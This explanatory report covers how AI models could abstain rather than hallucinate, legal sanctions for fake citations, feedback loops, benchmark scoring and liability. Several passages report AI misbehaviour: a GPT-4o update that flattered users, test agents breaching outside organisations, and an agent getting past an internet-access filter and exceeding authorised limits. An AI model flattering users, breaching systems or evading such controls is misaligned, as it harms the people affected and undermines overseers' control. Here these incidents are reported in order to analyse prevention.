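If a model can estimate its chance of being right but doesn't act on the estimate, an ordinary program can decide whether to show its answer. The model answers every question and gives a confidence, and the program shows the answer only if the confidence exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The company can then change the penalty by changing one number, and a higher threshold can never lead to more answers being shown.

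Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed scores on HLE at penalties of 10 or more. All ten models would have scored higher, but still below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. The program can't correct for overconfidence, such as when a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer. GPT-5-nano would have come closest to zero, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the program would have withheld nearly all its answers.

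A model's confidence therefore usually needs adjusting. Moon took each model's probability that its answer was true and used questions with known answers to work out how often answers at each level were correct. If answers with a raw score of 90% were correct only 60% of the time, for example, the program would treat that score as 60%. The table compares this method with the prompt that offered "I abstain". Scores are per 100 questions, averaged over the 12 small versions.

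| L | Prompt: answered | Prompt: accuracy | Prompt: score | Program: answered | Program: accuracy | Program: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 82% | 5 | 46% | 71% | 18 |
| 3 | 9% | 84% | 3 | 17% | 82% | 5 |
| 9 | 8% | 81% | −5 | 4% | 89% | 1 |

The program clearly did better at L = 1, where it answered far more questions and was still right often enough. At L = 3, the difference could be due to chance. When both methods answered the same number of questions, the program wasn't clearly better at choosing which ones to answer, so most of its gain came from answering a more suitable number.

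How well the adjustment works depends on which questions are used to calibrate it, and how many. Without any adjustment, the program scored −40 points per 100 questions at L = 3, which is worse than constant abstention. It also did worse than constant abstention when Moon calibrated the adjustment on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the more obscure PopQA, because it answered too many questions. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the adjustment to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, which did less harm. The company would need a few hundred questions like those its customers ask, with verified answers. On OLMo 3, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat constant abstention at L = 3, but 200 were enough.

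Confidence can also be estimated from repeated answers. The double-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used raised the scores of all four leading models at every stated penalty above zero. It needs no calibration questions, but it takes extra computation and can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

Stating the penalty for errors in a prompt sometimes works as well as using a program to filter answers by the model's stated confidence. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with showing only the answers that had the highest stated confidence, at equal coverage. With GPT-5 mini, the confidence ranking withheld 66% of the errors and kept 82% of the correct answers, while I-CALM withheld 64% and kept 81%. Averaged over three models, however, I-CALM did better on a measure that combines the two. Models trained at one fixed penalty can also beat a threshold on stated confidence, especially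 when L is high.

### Splitting the decision into steps

The company could have the model make the decision in steps instead of handing it to a program. The model would answer the question, estimate its chance of being right, then calculate whether answering is worth the risk. Moon reports that Wu, Tam and colleagues found models made better choices when they handled these steps separately, or when they were given the decision without the question. The higher scores in Moon's abstract exercise fit that finding.

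Asking for all the steps in one prompt may not be enough. In RiskEval, instructing models to use the confidence they had stated barely changed their behavior. Separate prompts stop the model from committing to an answer before it considers the penalty, but they require several calls per question.

Separating the steps also does not change the estimate, so an overconfident model will still answer too often. Once the company has a good estimate, comparing it with the threshold takes one line of code, so the company has little reason to leave that step to the model.

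### Training one model to follow any penalty

A developer could also vary the penalty for errors during training and state its value in each prompt, so that the model could learn what the number means. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested this on competition mathematics with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, chosen at random for each problem.

The resulting model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points across the whole range. Among separate models, each trained at one of those penalties, the rate varied by 34 points. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the one trained on all five. The researchers suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training, and that the model mostly learned a single policy suited to the average.

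Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning, but Moon reports that their model's decisions remained similarly insensitive to it.

Moon instead trained OLMo 3 on about 2,300 example questions, each with a threshold of 50% or 90% and a target response that followed the rule. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold and almost none at 90%, as intended. At a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered only 17%.

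Training with four thresholds worked better. The resulting model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It beat always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, but did no better than always abstaining at 75%. This was a single run, and it used 50% more training examples, which may partly explain the improvement. In another single run, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on only two thresholds and scored about 9 points per 100 questions at an unseen threshold of 75%, compared with −5 before training.

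A small change to the prompt also undid what OLMo 3 had learned. At a threshold of 75%, the version trained with two thresholds answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, both that version and the one trained with four thresholds answered over 90%. A company that relied on such training would have to retest the model after every prompt edit, even one unrelated to penalties.

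## What happens to the costs of errors after deployment

Most of the harm from a model's mistakes falls on people after deployment and is not part of the model's training or prompt. This harm can reduce later errors only if someone learns of it who can change the model or how people use it.

### From a false citation to a lost case

In June 2025, a lawyer in a New York trademark case filed a brief that cited 60 court decisions, 14 of which did not exist. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarises the two rulings that followed. The judge ordered the lawyer to explain, and the lawyer's reply contained another false citation. He then submitted a further brief with one more. In August he admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had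 never checked the citations himself.

In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a decision on the merits. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

| Where the error is | When | Information available | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply | By June 2025 | The prompt, the reply and the probabilities behind it | A program, which sends the reply |
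| With the lawyer | June 2025 | The reply, and perhaps a saved conversation | The lawyer, who can check the reply or file it |
| In court | June 2025 to October 2026 | The false citations and the lawyer's explanation | The judge |
| With the developer | No set time | Perhaps a complaint or a news story | Staff who review complaints |
| In a later model | The next training run, if at all | Any examples or tests that staff have added | The people who plan the training |

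The first three rows follow this case. The last two show what would have to happen for its cost to affect a later model.

Much of the useful information is lost along the way. The judge had to establish that the decisions didn't exist and that the lawyer had acted in bad faith. An engineer looking for the cause would also want to know the prompt, the model version, and whether the model had searched for the cases or written them from memory.

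Court records often don't include the name of the AI tool that was used. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them fake citations. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the 587 American entries that involve lawyers and found that only 117 included the tool's name.

Sometimes the lawyer doesn't supply the information. In another New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to describe in detail how she had drafted two briefs with fabricated citations. She never explained where the citations came from, according to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The judge fined her $2,500, but a developer couldn't learn from the ruling what to fix.

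None of these penalties changes the model, because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A fine for an invented citation, whatever its size, does not make the model less likely to invent another. Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so a lawyer who told the model about a sanction might get more careful answers, but only in that lawyer's conversations and only until somebody deletes the notes.

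The delay also matters because a developer could have replaced the model in the eight months between the trademark brief and the default judgment.

### Sanctions for false citations

By 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases. Vaquill counted 4 cases involving American lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026.

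Many entries record only a warning. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. Sums of money appear in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38, from a case in Oregon. These sums include both fines and awards of legal fees.

Some consequences are much worse than the median fine. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined at least two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience who resigned over a brief with fabricated quotations, and a large firm that paid more than $55,000 towards its opponents' fees. Clients can suffer too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on an appeal that included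 police testimony invented by ChatGPT.

The number of cases can rise while the error rate falls, so the rising count doesn't show that sanctions don't work. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% of them contain a false citation, and courts notice a tenth of those. That produces 20 cases. If lawyers file 60,000 such briefs the next year, 1% contain a false citation, and courts notice a fifth of those, there will be 120 cases, six times as many, even though the share of briefs with a false citation has halved.

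Both changes in this example are realistic, since more lawyers now use AI and judges have learned to look for its mistakes. The database also relies partly on people submitting cases, and a decision can come long after the filing. For the same reasons, a falling count wouldn't prove that sanctions work. A better test would be to take random samples of briefs from before and after a court introduced harsher penalties, check every citation, and compare the results with those from a court that made no change.

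Individual cases are just as hard to interpret, because lawyers who repeat a mistake attract attention and those who start checking after a first warning don't appear in the database again. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

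A typical fine may be too small to justify the work of checking. Suppose checking 60 citations takes five hours, at $300 an hour, and an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of a $3,000 fine. Checking costs $1,500 and saves $300 in expected fines. With these invented figures, checking is worthwhile only if the lawyer also counts the potential harm to the client's case and to his reputation, which may be much larger than the fine.

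If sanctions work, they probably work by making lawyers check citations more. Fewer false citations would then reach the courts, but the model would still invent as many as before.

Judges can also encourage lawyers to reveal how an error happened. Vaquill quotes an appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court told lawyers who discover an error to report it immediately and disclose its source. A fixed fine would give lawyers less reason to disclose this information. But the information goes to the court, and a developer benefits only if somebody passes it on.

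### Ratings and other feedback from users

Developers also collect feedback that can reach training much sooner than a court ruling can. Users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some report serious mistakes. Usage data show whether users accepted a suggestion, asked again or gave up. Developers may also train later models on conversations if their privacy rules allow it.

User feedback often fails to measure the loss an error eventually causes. A lawyer might give a persuasive brief a thumbs-up in June and learn in August that its citations are false. Unless he changes the rating, the training data will still label the brief a success.

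OpenAI described a related problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes to training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

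Training can make a model's answers less accurate even if the model recognises mistakes as well as before. Suppose a user proposes a mistaken legal argument. A reply that agrees scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval, while a reply that corrects the user scores 0.9 and 0.5. If the training score is the sum of the two, the correction scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.1. If approval counts twice as much as accuracy, agreement scores higher, by 2.0 to 1.9.

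The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later. The episode shows that users can approve of replies that serve them badly, but because several things had changed at once, it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

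Feedback works better when the consequences of an error appear quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gives an example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion within moments. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. The penalty is a third of the reward (L = 1/3), so the model should make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

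Cursor could release a version of the model and collect the data for the next update in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before and fewer unwanted ones. But the reward still measures programmers' approval, so an accepted edit counts as a success even if it contains a bug that causes damage six months later.

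Incident reports can contain details that ratings lack, but a person has to turn each report into something useful, such as a training example, a new test, a filter or an added instruction. A report about one fake court decision might lead to an update that prevents many other fakes, or to one that blocks only that fake.

Errors can also end up in later training data without any penalty attached. Court filings are often public, so a later model could be trained on a brief that cites invented decisions. A court order that identifies the decisions as false might help correct this, but only if it is in the training data too.

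### Choosing models by their test scores

Developers compare versions of a model on tests before release and usually publish some of the scores, so a test's scoring rule can influence which version people use. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by four popular leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

The WildBench test has a language model rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with some factual errors or invented details should get a 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem should get a 3 or 4. "I don't know" can therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

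The ranking of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini also depends on the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers, so any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2%.

OpenAI reports a similar pattern in its own test of o4-mini and a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before answering. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and the newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong.

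A scoring rule can also discourage developers from fixing a known problem. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This check lowered accuracy for all four models. The table shows the results in points per 100 questions, with a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy with check | Net score, one answer | Net score with check |
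|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

For every model, a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject the check, but one who went by the net score would adopt it if they could spare the extra computation.

The experiment doesn't measure how often developers make such choices. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so headline accuracy isn't the only factor in release decisions. Developers can choose which scores to pursue, and three of the four researchers have worked for one such developer, OpenAI. Changing the rules of popular tests would remove one reason to favour guessing, but nobody has measured how much it would lower error rates.

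### Leaderboards that penalise errors

AA-Omniscience already deducts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues instruct the model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong, so the instructions include the direction of the incentive. When they introduced the test in November 2025, the best net score was only 4.8.

On the version that Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published rates imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank above Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

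Developers could inflate such scores by training on the test questions, some of which are public. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Across 86 models, the average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

The penalty has less influence on Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate makes up 5%.

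If Fable 5.1 replaced some of its abstentions with correct answers, its hallucination rate would rise even though it made no more errors, because its wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Since the index combines these two measures, on the rounded figures one percentage point more correct answers would leave its contribution to the index almost unchanged, at about 8.4 points out of a possible 15.

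Other tests penalise errors by cancelling the credit for a task. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out office work in simulated business software, and an agent that breaks a safety condition scores zero for that task. A legal test that isn't part of the index also gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. These rules penalise errors by an agent that would otherwise succeed. But an agent that leaves a task undone also scores zero, so one that expects to fail can't lower its score by trying. In court, filing an invented decision can be much worse than filing nothing, as it was for the client in the trademark case.

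### How developers responded to the agent incidents of 2026

Developers acted much faster after several incidents with AI agents in mid-2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

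Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. A week later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

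In each case, people investigated and then decided to stop training, tighten controls or withhold a model. They could act within weeks partly because the agents ran on the developers' own systems, which recorded their actions. Pauses and withheld releases also prevent errors by reducing use, which is a form of avoidance by the developer. The September incident shows that the August measures hadn't solved the problem, although there might have been more incidents without them.

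### Whether liability would reduce model errors

If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a direct financial reason to prevent it. At present, American courts usually hold the lawyer who signed a brief responsible for its citations, even if they came from a specialist legal tool. This is partly reasonable, because a lawyer can look up a decision before filing and knows how much depends on it, but it means the developer doesn't lose anything directly.

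A liable developer could respond by improving the model, for example by having it check every citation against a legal database. This should help but doesn't guarantee accuracy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that search for sources still produced hallucinations at rates of 17% to 33%.

The developer could also make the model decline more legal questions, block them, buy insurance or add warnings. Declining would deprive users of some correct answers, while insurance and warnings wouldn't change the model's answers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. If warnings are enough to avoid liability, developers have less reason to pay for better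 accuracy.

No study seems to have compared the error rates of AI models under different liability rules. Medicine provides indirect evidence, because the risk of malpractice claims varies between places and over time. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found little evidence that a greater risk of liability improves care. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one.

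The same amount of damages could justify a much larger investment in accuracy for an AI developer than for a doctor. Insurance covers most doctors' losses, and each doctor can improve only their own work, whereas a developer can reduce errors for millions of users by changing one model. But a claim against a developer requires evidence that its model caused the loss, and most of the lawyers' cases in Charlotin's database don't name the tool. Liability would be more likely to reduce model errors if legal tools recorded the model version, the prompt and the sources behind each citation.
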